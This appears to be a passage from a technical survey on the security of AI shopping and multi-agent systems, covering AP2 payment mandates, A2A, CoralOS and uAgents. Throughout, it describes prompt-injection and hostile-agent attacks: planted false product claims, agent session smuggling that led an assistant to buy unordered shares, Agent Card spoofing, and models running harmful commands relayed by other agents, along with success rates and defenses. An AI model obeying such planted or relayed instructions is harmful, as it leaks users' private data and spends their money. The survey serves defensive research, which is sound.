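The closest evidence on newer models comes from a different kind of test. In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, a September preprint, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) gave shopping agents a choice of products and added a false statement to the merchant's text. A typical statement was that the cheaper product had been discontinued and that a more expensive one was its in-stock successor. It contained no instruction for the model to recognize and refuse.

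The researchers tested 17 Google models and one each from OpenAI and Anthropic, using 90 scenarios. The table gives a selection of the results.

| Model | Share of replies that recommended the promoted product |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 67.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 23.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.2% |

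Newer models were not reliably safer, since Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse than its predecessor. Claude Opus 5 usually treated the claim as something to verify. It asked the merchant about availability, suggested a third product or declined to recommend the unfamiliar brand. The test settings could also make a model look safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro at first scored zero only because a length limit cut off its replies before it named a product.

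Models that have learned to refuse planted instructions may still accept planted factual claims. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed an instruction to promote a product in 7 of 90 scenarios, but acted on a factual claim in 9 of 32. The scenarios differed, so the comparison is only rough. A human shopper might also believe a merchant who says a product is no longer available, but could check the manufacturer's website. Most of the models accepted the merchant's claim without checking.

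The same approach worked on uAgents and CoralOS, which are also software for connecting agents. With the added sentence, the shopping agent chose the more expensive product over the cheaper one in all 30 trials on uAgents and in 29 of 30 on CoralOS. Without it, neither agent chose the more expensive product in 30 trials.

Louck and colleagues also tested Google's consumer assistant. When they pasted the most persuasive version of the claim into the chat, the assistant rejected it in all eight trials. When the assistant fetched a web page containing the same sentence, it recommended the more expensive product in all 12 trials. A page without the claim never had this effect. These samples are small, but they suggest that the assistant's protection covered text from the user but not text it retrieved. An agent would normally receive a seller's description by retrieving it.

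### How AP2 authorizes a payment

Once the assistant has chosen a seller, both sides need evidence of what the user agreed to buy. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in 2025, provides this evidence through mandates, which are signed records of the user's authorization. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists AP2 alongside other agent payment protocols, including x402 and the Machine Payments Protocol.

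Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, trace a purchase under AP2 version 0.2, which came out in April 2026. If the traveler stays online to approve the hotel booking, it proceeds as follows:

1. The shopping agent and the merchant put together a cart, and the merchant signs the final checkout.
2. The agent asks the credential provider, such as the company behind the user's digital wallet, which payment methods are available, and picks one.
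3. The agent drafts two mandates. The checkout mandate authorizes this purchase, and the payment mandate authorizes the amount.
4. The user sees the content of both on the trusted surface, a screen separate from the agent, and approves them. The mandates are now ready for signing, either with the user's own key or with the key of a company that the other parties trust to run the agent.
5. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and issues a token for this payment.
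6. The merchant compares the checkout mandate with the checkout it originally signed, and the payment processor completes the payment.
7. The agent receives receipts for the checkout and the payment, which the parties can keep as evidence in case of a dispute.

A hash, a short fingerprint that software computes from a file, connects the two mandates to the merchant's checkout:

hash in checkout mandate = hash in payment mandate = H(signed checkout)

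If someone changes the room price after the merchant has signed, the checkout's hash changes and no longer matches the mandates. The same check stops an attacker from attaching the payment mandate to another purchase.

The user can also leave before the agent has found a hotel, after approving open mandates. These contain the agent's public key and set limits on what it may buy, such as a maximum of €150 a night and a list of acceptable sellers. When the agent finds a suitable room, it signs the final, closed mandates itself. The merchant and the credential provider then check that the purchase stays within the limits. A misled agent can still make a bad choice within them, so a mandate with a high price limit and no list of sellers offers little protection.

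A marketplace may appear in AP2 as a single merchant while it passes orders to many smaller sellers. Aviv and colleagues point out that a user could approve a purchase from the marketplace without learning who supplies the item, sets its price or holds the evidence for a dispute. The signatures would be valid even though the user had knowingly agreed to deal only with the marketplace.

### What a seller can change before anyone signs

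AP2's security document acknowledges that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and treats every agent as a potential attacker. It aims to limit the damage through the restrictions in open mandates. The signatures protect a transaction after the parties sign it, but they do not cover the product descriptions and messages that led to it.

Aviv and colleagues catalogued 48 threats to AP2 and rated eight of them as high risk in at least one type of deployment. They scored each threat by averaging two numbers out of 10, one for its general severity and one for how much an agent's independence, tools and other traits make it worse. They then multiplied the average by 0.97, because the attacks have worked in demonstrations but are not known to have worked in real use. For example, misleading the agent before signing gets a score of (8.3 + 6.5) / 2 × 0.97 = 7.2, just above the high-risk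 threshold of 7. They found no complete public deployment of AP2 to test, so they demonstrated the high-risk threats on a system they had built.

In January 2026, *Whispers of Wealth* (Debi and Zhu, 2026) showed that planted text could mislead a shopping agent that used AP2. According to Louck and colleagues, that test covered a single task, buying basketball shoes, with ten trials. Their own study ran 50 trials for each of two attacks, using Google's sample code with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the sample agents' default model.

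In one attack, a product description contained an instruction for the shopping agent to look up another user's payment methods. The lookup function accepted any email address the agent supplied, and the agent obtained the other user's details in 90% of trials. These details were labels such as the card type and last digits, not full card numbers, and all the users were fictional. In the other attack, the description led the agent to corrupt the cart, for example by adding an item or raising a price. This attack succeeded in 56% of trials.

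The researchers reached these rates by rewording the descriptions over three rounds, which raised the success rate of the lookup attack from 32% to 60% and then 90%. A malicious seller could do the same, but their first attempt would probably succeed less often.

AP2's built-in limits can stop some of the damage if developers set them. The sample agent for purchases made while the user is present leaves them empty, while the one for purchases made while the user is absent sets a list of permitted payees and a maximum amount. Louck and colleagues applied such limits to corrupted purchases from 27 models. The list of payees stopped all 634 attempts to redirect a payment, and a maximum equal to the requested price stopped all 534 inflated prices. Neither limit would have stopped the 597 cases in which the merchant added an extra item without raising the total.

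A-VIP, a proposed additional layer, compares the signed cart with what the merchant originally displayed. It also ties each wallet lookup to the user's login, so the agent cannot look up another account. These checks caught the forged carts and lookups without using a model to interpret the text. However, they accepted all 68 carts that resulted from false claims about stock, because each contained a real product at its displayed price.

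For those cases, A-VIP asks the user to confirm whenever the agent picks a product that costs more than the cheapest one meeting the request. This flagged all 68 of them. It also interrupted 16 of 24 legitimate purchases of more expensive products, which were all the ones where the user had not set a budget. The confirmation helps only if the user investigates the price difference, since the prompt cannot show whether the cheaper product is unavailable. The check also misses a dishonest seller whose product is the cheapest.

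### The Ariel University study of AP2, CoralOS and uAgents

The attacks on shopping agents depend partly on the model. But Louck's July study focused on what he calls structural attacks, which exploit the surrounding software and work with any model. He reported 32 separate flaws across three platforms and counted a combination of three of them as a 33rd finding.

| Platform | Findings | How Louck established them |
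|---|---|---|
| CoralOS, a server that coordinates agents and pays through the Solana blockchain | 11 | Nine on a running copy, two from the code |
| Fetch.ai uAgents | 8 | One with the real software, one that follows from it, one by reproducing the fault, five from the code |
| AP2 version 0.2.0 | 14 | Thirteen from the code alone, one also on a running server |

The study reports a 100% success rate for every attack Louck ran, once the attacker had the necessary position, such as control of a directory or access to a server's logs. The rate doesn't show how easily an attacker could gain that position. Most of the AP2 findings have no measured success rate because Louck reached them by reading the code.

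The most serious CoralOS finding is that a server hiring an agent from another server pays whatever wallet address that server returns. Louck ran the real function against his own server, and it accepted his address without any check. He did not complete a transfer on the blockchain, because the service that hands out test currency had limited his requests. A dishonest seller would supply its own wallet anyway, so this flaw matters most when an impostor replaces a seller the client has reason to trust.

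Louck combined this flaw with two others in a single run. A fake marketplace supplied a payment agent whose description contained a planted instruction. When CoralOS started the agent, the agent's secret appeared in the server's logs within 138 milliseconds, and Louck used it to enter the session. A fake server then supplied the attacker's wallet address. To repeat this, an attacker would have to control or imitate two servers and read the victim's logs.

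Several AP2 flaws involve missing checks on who is making a request. *AIP-Bench*, the dataset that accompanies the study, describes how an attacker could send someone else's email address to the credential provider and receive that person's payment methods. The planted product descriptions later exploited the same gap through an honest user's agent. Louck tested only one flaw on a running AP2 server, where the merchant's tools answered a client that had not logged in.

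Another flaw could let someone spend a payment token twice. The sample code checks that a token is unused, makes the payment and only then marks the token as used. If two copies of the program handle the same token at once, both may find it unused. Louck rebuilt this part of the software and sent pairs of requests to it. A single copy never paid twice, but two copies did in 30% to 57% of trials, depending on the delay between the check and the update. When he synchronized the requests exactly, the two copies paid twice every time.

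Louck describes all three platforms as production systems, but for AP2 he examined Google's sample code in Python. Of the 14 flaws, three are absent from Google's version in the programming language Go, and he found eight in both versions. He attributes the other three to gaps in the AP2 specification. No company is known to have lost money through these flaws, and a company that writes its own software could avoid most of them. The risk is that developers will copy the samples, as they may have done with the flawed sample code for A2A.

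To address these flaws, Louck built PCAT, a program that sits between agents and the services they use. It blocks directory answers without a valid signature, checks that a wallet belongs to the party claiming it, and handles payments one at a time. In his tests, it stopped most of the attacks that pass through it and blocked none of 10,000 legitimate requests. Fourteen of the flaws are outside its reach, for example in how a platform stores its keys, and need their own fixes. PCAT also works only if directories sign their answers. Nobody independent of Louck appears to have evaluated it.

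He notified all three projects on 6 July 2026 and published the preprint three weeks later, withholding the exact locations of the flaws until 4 October. CoralOS and Fetch.ai had not replied when the preprint appeared. CoralOS 1.4.0 had fixed one flaw, a race in its budget check, but the other ten findings still applied to that version. Google's reward program for open-source software declined the AP2 reports as out of scope, based on its tiers, without disputing the flaws.

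Google responded differently to the report on planted product descriptions. According to Louck and colleagues, it accepted the leak of another user's payment details as a moderate-severity bug and assigned an engineer, but the fix depended on a change elsewhere. As of September, the attack still worked on the current sample code, and Google was still reviewing the findings about false product claims.

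## What a correctly authenticated outside agent can still do

A business partner can cheat a client without using a false identity. Suppose the travel company's agent has verified the airline's Agent Card, checked its server certificate and logged in. The airline's agent then requests the customer's full calendar to find the most convenient flight. The identity checks have all succeeded, but they don't test whether booking a flight requires a calendar.

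An authenticated agent can become hostile in several ways. Its owner may be dishonest from the start, or may change the agent once clients rely on it. An intruder may take over the server and use its credentials. An honest owner's agent may also follow a planted instruction that it reads, as ServiceNow's agents did when they copied a confidential ticket. If this happened to the airline's agent, the airline wouldn't know that its agent was attacking a partner.

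### How a hostile agent differs from a hostile document

A hostile remote agent receives the client's request and sees the response to every message it sends, whereas an attacker who plants a hostile document has to write it before knowing which agent will read it, what tools that agent has or what its user wants. If the client refuses to share the customer's calendar, the remote agent can ask for the customer's free dates, and then ask why the other dates are taken. It can store each answer and use it in a later task.

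Knowledge of the conversation may also make an attack more convincing. *ContextLure* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who silently reads a harmless conversation, picks out details such as the user's concerns, and presents them as reasons for an unauthorized action. A remote agent can get such details without spying, because the client sends them as part of the task.

*ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) measures how well assistants resist a hostile agent over several turns. Seven models acted as personal assistants that had to plan a trip, buy a home or arrange insurance with the help of an outside service agent. The assistants had access to a fictional user's emails, medical history and financial records, and could send email, change the calendar and cancel insurance. The test includes 864 attacks across 12 user profiles. In 611, the outside agent seeks private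 information, and in 253 it tries to get the assistant to act against the user's wishes. In one attack, the outside agent suggests canceling a fertility appointment to reduce the stress of house hunting.

The table shows the results for travel planning.

| Model | Privacy attacks that succeeded | Security attacks that succeeded | Share of the plan completed during the privacy tests |
|---|---|---|---|
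| GPT-5 | 88.5% | 55.3% | 96.6% |
| Grok 3 | 68.0% | 42.9% | 99.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.2% | 32.6% | 90.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.8% | 4.4% | 95.2% |
| o3-mini | 53.4% | 17.7% | 75.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 32.5% | 2.2% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.6% | 19.0% | 83.1% |

Models that completed more of the plan generally revealed more private information. Claude 3.5 Haiku leaked relatively little, but it left about a third of the plan unfinished. Claude Sonnet 4 was useful and still refused most harmful actions, but it was much worse at protecting information.

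Some of the privacy failures are minor. An attack counts as successful if the assistant tells an estate agent how often named relatives visit, when "needs a guest room" would have been enough. But Claude Sonnet 4 also gave away information unrelated to the task in 57.7% of such attacks in insurance and 71.7% in real estate. GPT-5 judged all the conversations, including its own, and a language model simulated the user's files and tools, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the large differences between models.

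The hostile requests usually came in the second or third turn, after the two agents had made real progress, and often used official-sounding phrases such as "standard protocol". Gomaa and colleagues describe this pattern but did not measure how much the earlier, cooperative turns contributed to the attacks.

An attack can also outlast the conversation if the client saves what it reads. In a test reported in *Bad Memory* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 recognized a planted rule promoting a brand and refused to follow it. But the model left the user to delete the rule, so it remained for later sessions.

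### Agent session smuggling

In October 2025, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated an attack it calls agent session smuggling. The client sends a normal request, and the remote agent sends extra questions or instructions while it works, then returns the answer the client wanted.

Both demonstrations used a financial assistant as the client agent and a research assistant as the hostile remote agent. According to eSecurity Planet's *When AI Agents Go Rogue*, Unit 42 built them with A2A and Google's Agent Development Kit.

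In the first demonstration, the user looked up their investments and then asked for a briefing on AI market news. The financial assistant delegated the briefing to the research assistant, which replied with a series of harmless-looking questions. The financial assistant's answers gradually revealed its standing instructions, its list of tools, the formats for calling them and the whole conversation with the user.

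In the second, the research assistant already knew which tools the financial assistant had. Before providing the news summary, it sent additional requirements that led the financial assistant to call its stock-buying tool and buy ten shares the user had not ordered.

Unit 42 could see these steps because it used a developer interface. In an ordinary chat window, the user would probably have seen only the request and the finished summary. They might notice the purchase later in their portfolio, but would have little reason to connect it with a news briefing.

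Unit 42 says its research doesn't reveal a vulnerability in A2A itself. It attributes the problem to agents' trust in one another and expects the same risk in any protocol that supports remembered, multi-turn conversations. This is consistent with the specification, which doesn't limit what a remote agent may ask for when it pauses a task. A server that followed every rule could therefore carry out the attack, so the client has to guard against it.

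Unit 42 considers MCP less suited to the attack because MCP servers generally handle each call separately and don't use a language model. But a company could put a model behind its MCP server and keep a record of earlier calls, and the client couldn't tell.

The demonstrations show that the attack can work, but Unit 42 built both agents and reports no success rate. It had not seen anyone use the method against a real target. Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, has an interest in the subject because it sells products for detecting attacks on AI agents, but Unit 42's main recommendation, requiring a person to approve sensitive actions, doesn't depend on those products.

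### The six attacks in A2ASecBench

*A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates for six attacks on A2A systems. The paper appeared at ICLR, a peer-reviewed machine learning conference. The researchers, who work at four universities, adapted the A2A project's official sample application to travel, health care and finance. In each version, a host agent receives the user's request and passes work to three remote agents. All the agents used Gemini 2.5 Flash.

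The researchers also repeated four of the attacks with NeMo Guardrails, Nvidia's software for filtering a language model's inputs and outputs. Ranges in the table cover the three domains.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Success without the filter | Success with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Card spoofing | Publishes near-copies of a real agent's card | 82–83% | Not tested |
| Capability cloaking | Runs an agent with hidden functions that its card doesn't mention | 100% | Not tested |
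| Half-open task flooding | Starts many tasks that pause for more information and never supplies it | 100% | 85–91% |
| Cycle overflow | Sends a request that makes two agents revise each other's results endlessly | 100% | 66–73% |
| Agent-side request forgery | Gives a remote agent an address in that agent's own private network to fetch | 100% | 23–48% |
| Artifact-triggered script injection | Returns a document with code that could run in the user's browser | 100% | 91–94% |

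A hostile remote agent could use card spoofing, capability cloaking or script injection. The other three attacks start with the user or client. An airline would still have to consider them, because the travel company's agent is the authenticated outsider to the airline.

Some of the 100% rates measure something short of completed harm. For script injection, Li and colleagues counted an attack as successful when a document containing a marker text reached the client agent, whether or not a browser ran any code. For capability cloaking, an attack succeeded if the system didn't detect the dishonest agent. That agent had instructions to multiply its numbers by 100 to 1,000 and add a banner stating that all the data was fabricated. The sample application evidently didn't check whether answers were plausible.

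Capability cloaking by one dishonest agent also lowered the system's scores on harmless requests, by 20% in travel (from 0.853 to 0.682), 32% in health care (from 0.872 to 0.595) and 22% in finance (from 0.962 to 0.749). The loss probably depends on how much of the work goes to the dishonest agent, so a larger system might lose less.

Card spoofing is the only attack that the researchers broke down by model. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were consistently vulnerable, while Grok 4 did best but still failed some of the time. Each model had to pick the one genuine card from a list that also contained altered copies. Some copies replaced a letter with a similar one from the Cyrillic alphabet, and others changed only the version number. If a list contains k fakes and one genuine card, a random choice selects a fake with probability:

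P = k / (k + 1)

| Number of fake cards | Measured success of the attack | Expected from a random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76% | 75% |
| 5 | 87% | 83% |
| 7 | 95% | 88% |
| 10 | 82–83% on average across models | 91% |

The measured rates are close to chance, so the models mostly couldn't tell the cards apart, and the attack didn't need to persuade them of anything. Nobody could identify the genuine card from a version number alone. Software that verifies signatures could reject the copies before the model sees them, if the client already knows the real owner's key.

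### What the sample applications show about real products

A2A's official samples are teaching examples and lack many protections that a company might add before going live. A server can limit each client's unfinished tasks and stop a loop after a fixed number of steps. A web page can remove active code from a document before displaying it. The 100% rates show that the samples didn't do these things and that A2A doesn't do them automatically, but they don't measure how many commercial products are vulnerable.

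The results are most relevant to companies that built their products from the samples. Other companies should also try the attacks on their own systems, since the same patterns worked elsewhere. On Agent Network Protocol, card spoofing succeeded in 98% of trials, and the other five attacks succeeded every time. Three of the attacks also succeeded every time on LangGraph, a toolkit for building multi-agent systems.

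The test of NeMo Guardrails was also limited because Li and colleagues placed it between the user and the application, where it could check the user's requests and the final answers but not the messages between agents. A filter on each A2A connection might do better, but it would still need to count open tasks to recognize flooding, because each request looks normal by itself.

Li and colleagues recommend instructing the host agent to refuse private addresses and remove scripts from documents. A developer can enforce both rules more reliably in ordinary code, which a persuasive message cannot override.

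### Whether models obey other agents more readily than people

In July 2025, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues at the University of Calabria reported in *The Dark Side of LLMs* that models would run a harmful command for another agent after refusing it from a user or a document. They gave 18 models access to a computer's command line and tried to get them to install a program that let an attacker control the machine.

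| Where the command came from | Models that ran it at least once |
|---|---|
| The user | 17 of 18 (94.4%) |
| Hidden text in a document | 15 of 18 (83.3%) |
| Another agent, which had read the hidden text | 18 of 18 (100%) |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 did not run the command when it came from the document. Llama 4 also did not run it when it came from the user. All three models ran it when it came from another agent.

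These percentages are shares of models, not attempts. The researchers used six versions of the attack and ran each up to three times, so a model counted as vulnerable if it failed once in as many as 18 tries. For the most effective version, the success rate was 77.8% when the attack came from a document and 100% when it came from another agent. The gap remains, but it may not result from trust in other agents.

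The three settings used the same command but different surrounding text. The user's message and the document contained aggressive phrases, such as an order to ignore everything the model knew, which may have alerted the models that refused. The other agent sent only the command. The agent receiving it also had the sole job of carrying out the other agent's instructions and returning the results. Isolating the effect of trust would have required sending the bare command from a user to an agent with the same job.

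No one appears to have directly repeated this work with leading models from 2026. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that attacks through messages between agents succeeded in 31% of attempts on a six-agent system, and that attacks that spread from one agent to the rest succeeded in 28%. But the paper used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, which are older than most of the models in the Calabria study.

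*Same Payload, Different Channel* (Syed and Yasaei, 2026), from the University of Arizona, has the better experimental design. It tested ten open-weight models with identical malicious instructions in different places and kept the available tools the same. Most models followed the instructions more often when they came from the user than when they came from a tool. Llama 3.3 70B, which the Calabria study also tested, followed 79.3% of the instructions from the user and 40.1% of those from tools.

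The position of the text within a tool mattered even more. Among models trained specifically for tool use, an instruction succeeded in 53.3% of cases when it was in a tool's description and 6.7% when it was in the tool's output. In A2A clients that treat remote agents as tools, as Eon's does, the Agent Card supplies the description and the remote agent's reply is the output, so hostile text on a card may be more dangerous than the same text in a reply. Syed and Yasaei did not test messages labeled as coming from another agent, so the original question remains open.

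Trust may also depend on the role a sender claims. In the *ClawSafety* (2026) case studies, agents trusted an "operational peer" more than a superior, and system emails least. They appeared to judge whether someone in that role would plausibly make the request. A hotel's agent could exploit this by asking for guest details that hotels often need.

Newer models still follow hostile instructions in text from outside sources, although the rates vary widely. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) ran one set of tests, which included tampering with legal documents, on models in their makers' own agent software. The attacks succeeded 58.1% of the time against GPT-5.4, 56.3% against Gemini 3 Pro and 9.5% against Claude Opus 4.6. *LivePI* (2026) tested five models on 169 cases and also found Claude Opus 4.6 the most resistant, with 10.7% of attacks succeeding. Choosing a more resistant model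 reduces the risk considerably, but a remote agent that can try ten times in one conversation may still succeed against a model that usually refuses.

### Treating replies as data

A client can remove hostile wording before its main model reads a reply. Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025), in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, do this by converting each message into a form with fixed fields. Suppose a hotel's agent offers a room for "about 145 euros a night" and adds that the assistant must cancel the user's other booking immediately. The conversion has three stages:

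1. A separate language model reads the message and fills in fields such as the price per night and the dates. The form has no field for instructions.
2. Ordinary software checks every entry. A price has to be a number, and a room type has to be one of a few permitted words. The software removes anything else.
3. The software replaces the hotel's name with a label such as "hotel_1", because a name field could otherwise contain an instruction. It restores the real name when the assistant replies.

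A second filter makes personal information less precise before the assistant receives it. For example, it replaces a home address with "departing from the Paris area", so the assistant cannot reveal the street.

In the ConVerse tests, the two filters cut the success rate of security attacks on GPT-5 from 60% to 3% and of privacy attacks from 84% to 10%, while the quality of the plans stayed the same or improved. These are the strongest results discussed here for any defense against a hostile remote agent. However, Abdelnabi and Gomaa created both the filters and ConVerse, and they derived the filters' rules from sample conversations about the same kinds of task.

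Fixed fields keep out instructions, but an outside agent can still fill them with false information. A false price fits a numeric field, and an availability field would accept a false claim that the cheaper product has sold out. *MetaPI* (2026) describes successful attacks of this kind, where an agent can recognize that text comes from outside and still act on a harmful value in it. The client therefore has to check important values against another source, such as the hotel's own website.

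The method also needs a separate set of fields for each kind of task, which is practical for hotel bookings but much harder for a general assistant. Some legitimate replies also contain instructions. *RAISED* (2026) describes a service that tells the agent to enter a code sent to the user's inbox. The assistant has to follow that instruction to finish the task, but if it followed every outside instruction, it could give an attacker a login code.

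### Asking the user outside the conversation

For sensitive actions, Unit 42 recommends that the software pause the agent and ask the user to confirm through a channel the language model can't influence, such as a fixed part of the screen or a phone notification. The channel has to be separate because an attacker could otherwise answer the agent's confirmation questions himself, as happened in the BodySnatcher attack on ServiceNow. In Unit 42's second demonstration, a notification would have given the user a chance to stop the purchase of ten shares.

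*Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) measures the drawbacks of a similar safeguard in an assistant called Fo. Its guardrails hold certain messages until the user approves them and usually remove private details before delivery. The study compares Fo with three base models and with a version of Fo that has no guardrails.

| Version | User replies per task in the trust tests | Legitimate actions that went through |
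|---|---|---|
| Base models | 0.23–0.50 | 94–95% |
| Fo's software without guardrails | 0.77 | 93% |
| Fo with guardrails | 0.82 | 91% |

The guardrails themselves added only about one extra reply in every 20 tasks and reduced legitimate actions by two percentage points. Most of the additional questions came from the rest of Fo's software. The base models caused clear harm in 9% to 19% of the runs that contained a hazard, so many users might accept a few more questions. But the study used a simulated user, which doesn't tire of notifications as a person might.

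The guardrails stopped unrequested emails before they left, but they did not make the assistant's own decisions much safer, since it still tried to send nearly as many. Where no guardrail covered an action, such as accepting a meeting on the user's behalf, Fo committed the user as readily as the version without guardrails. A developer therefore has to anticipate every type of action that needs approval.

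Approval also works poorly for conversations that leak information gradually. In Unit 42's first demonstration, the financial assistant only answered questions and never took an obviously sensitive action. A user who had to approve every answer would gain little over talking to the research assistant directly. Unit 42 suggests showing users the agent's activity as it happens, but this helps only if users watch it.

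### Limiting what the client can do after reading outside text

A developer can also restrict the client's tools once a reply from outside has reached its model. For example, the financial assistant's software could block the tool for buying stock after any message from the research assistant, until the user makes a new request. This would have prevented the unauthorized purchase, however persuasive the message was. However, the user could no longer ask the assistant to read the news and buy shares immediately if it was good.

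Some existing defenses go further and use the user's request to fix the whole sequence of actions before the agent reads anything else. Abdelnabi and colleagues explain that this works poorly for open conversations between agents. The travel company's agent can't know in advance that an airline will offer a different date or ask about luggage, so a rigid plan would block useful negotiations as well as attacks.

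Tools allow more flexibility if they are truly narrow. When Lupinacci and colleagues gave the receiving agent a tool meant only to test a network connection, the attack through another agent failed on all three models they tried. The agents took the network address from the message and dropped the harmful command. The attack worked again when the tool gave access to a program that could start other programs. The same attack from a user or a document succeeded even with the connection-testing tool, because the models passed the harmful command to it.

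Another approach is to let the client act but check each action against the original request. Unit 42 proposes recording the purpose of the task at the start and ending the conversation if the remote agent moves too far from it. This could catch a stock purchase during a news briefing. It would be less useful when a hostile request resembles the real task, as most did in ConVerse.

*SIEVE* (2025) tests a defense that scores whether an action is relevant and necessary for the user's task. Ordinary attacks succeeded in 5.94% of cases. When the attacker knew the scoring rules and rewrote each message to fit them, the rate rose to 7.5%, and the assistant's score for completing the user's tasks under attack fell from 43.8% to 38.4%. The attacker had one rewrite per case, whereas a remote agent could keep adjusting its messages. *Bad Memory* describes earlier work in which attackers adapted to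 12 published defenses and got past them, often in more than 90% of attempts.

A client can also limit the damage by keeping valuable data away from its model. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a system in which the agent handles placeholders and a trusted program inserts the real values into outgoing messages. A misled assistant could then reveal only a placeholder for the user's card number. The trusted program would still have to check the recipient, since otherwise it would insert the real number into a message to the attacker.

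The same framework includes a cancellation window, during which the user can reverse an agreement before it becomes binding. A traveler could use it to undo a hotel booking that a hostile agent had pushed through, but not to take back a passport number the assistant had already sent.

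## Ways to carry identity and authority across company boundaries

A client can restrict its own tools after reading a hostile reply, but the other companies in a chain still won't know who asked for the work. A2A checks each connection separately, so the customer's identity isn't passed beyond the first agent. The main remedies add signed records of who an agent is, whom it is working for or what it may do.

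### Delegation with signed tokens

OAuth 2.0, one of the five login types in A2A, has an extension called token exchange that can carry a user's identity from one agent to the next. It has been an internet standard since January 2020. An agent gives a login server the token it received and gets a new one for the next step. The new token can name the person the work is for (the subject), the agent doing it (the actor), and any earlier actors. The server signs the token, so an agent can't change the names.

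The standard treats earlier actors as background information. When deciding whether to grant access, a company that receives the token may consider only the subject, the current actor and the token's other main entries. The list of earlier actors is therefore more useful to investigators than to the server deciding on a request.

A token can also name its intended recipient. If the travel company's agent sends the booking service a token that names that service, the airline will refuse the token if the booking service forwards it. This prevents a recipient from reusing the token elsewhere, but a thief could still present a copy to the named recipient, because an ordinary OAuth token works for whoever holds it.

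Two further standards tie a token to a private key that the sender never hands over:

- With mutual TLS, the login server puts a fingerprint of the client's certificate in the token, and the recipient checks that the connection uses the same certificate.
- With DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), a standard since September 2023, the client signs a short proof for every request. The proof covers the web address, the type of request, the time, a unique number and a fingerprint of the token, but not the content of the message.

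These measures only work if the recipient trusts the login server that issued the token, and two companies usually have separate servers. An Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) draft on chaining identity across domains describes a way to connect them. The first company's server issues a signed statement for the second company's server, which checks it and issues its own token. The companies must agree beforehand to accept each other's statements, so this suits named partners better than strangers in a marketplace.

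Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) object in *InterSAGE* that OAuth assumes a person is present to approve an application's access, whereas two agents are both programs. OAuth's usual login page does require a person, but token exchange runs between servers with nobody present. Their stronger objection is that OAuth identifies a client's account, but not who built the agent or which code it runs.

### The chain of A, B and C with these checks

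In the earlier loyalty-points booking, the travel company's agent A hired the booking service's agent B, which hired the airline's agent C. Suppose all four companies, including the bank, now accept the necessary login servers, and every token names its recipient and is tied to its sender's key. The booking would proceed as follows:

1. The customer logs in to A. A obtains a token with the customer as subject, A as actor and B as recipient, valid for one booking.
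2. A sends B the task, the token and proof that it holds the matching key.
3. B exchanges the token for one with the customer as subject, B as actor and C as recipient. The server ties this token to B's key.
4. C checks the token. It now knows which customer B is working for and can limit B to that customer's bookings.
5. C pauses the task to ask for the points. Its request, which names the airline and includes its public key, goes back through B and A.
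6. The customer logs in at the bank and sees the airline's name and the number of points. The bank issues a token tied to the airline's key.
7. C uses the token to collect the points. Even if the token passes through B on the way, B cannot use it.

A dishonest B could try to interfere at several of these steps.

| What B tries | What happens |
|---|---|
| Request a booking for a customer who did not send it a task | The login server refuses at step 3, because B has no token for that customer |
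| Forward A's token to C and pose as A | C refuses at step 4, because the token names B as its recipient and B lacks A's key |
| Replace the airline's request for points with its own | The bank refuses at step 6 if it doesn't recognize B; otherwise the customer has to notice the wrong name |
| Copy the points token and spend it | The bank refuses at step 7, because B lacks the airline's key |
| Change the route or price limit before passing on the task | Nothing stops it |
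| Choose a poor flight within the customer's limits | Nothing stops it |

The credential theft that Lotfi and colleagues describe therefore fails at the bank. The substitution would be harder if the airline signed its request for points and the bank accepted only requests signed by airlines it knows.

It is harder to prevent B from changing the task, because B writes its own message to C. A would have to sign the customer's instructions, and C would have to receive the signed original along with B's request. AP2's mandates do this for purchases, but A2A has no standard field for it. A signature can't prevent the poor flight, since B has stayed within its instructions.

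### Identifiers, credentials and workload identities

Other remedies let an agent prove something about itself without an account at the other company.

| Method | What it proves | Whom the other side has to trust | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralized identifier | The caller controls the key behind a name | The system that publishes the key | Who owns the name |
| Verifiable credential | An issuer made a signed statement about the caller | The issuer | Whether the issuer checked properly |
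| SPIFFE identity | The caller is a particular program on its operator's systems | The operator's identity server | Who built the program and whom it is working for |

An airline with a decentralized identifier, as in Agent Network Protocol, can use a verifiable credential to show that it is an airline, which the identifier alone can't show. For example, an aviation regulator could sign a statement that the identifier's holder is a licensed airline. The travel company's agent would check the regulator's signature and ask the airline's agent to prove that it holds the key that matches the identifier.

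Credentials could also replace some of the unverified skill claims on an Agent Card. In InterSAGE, the company that runs a tool can sign a statement that a particular agent may use it. A client checks that the signature is valid, the statement names this agent, the agent's own permissions allow the tool, and the statement has not expired or been revoked. An agent that claims to book rooms at 40 Oslo hotels could show credentials from the hotels' reservation systems. These would prove that it has access, but not that it offers fair prices or handles guests' data properly.

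SPIFFE gives a running program a short-lived identity after checking where it runs, so developers don't have to store a permanent password or API key. It works well inside one company. Two companies can accept each other's SPIFFE identities if they exchange the keys needed to verify them. But if an airline and a booking service did this, the airline would learn only which of the booking service's programs had called.

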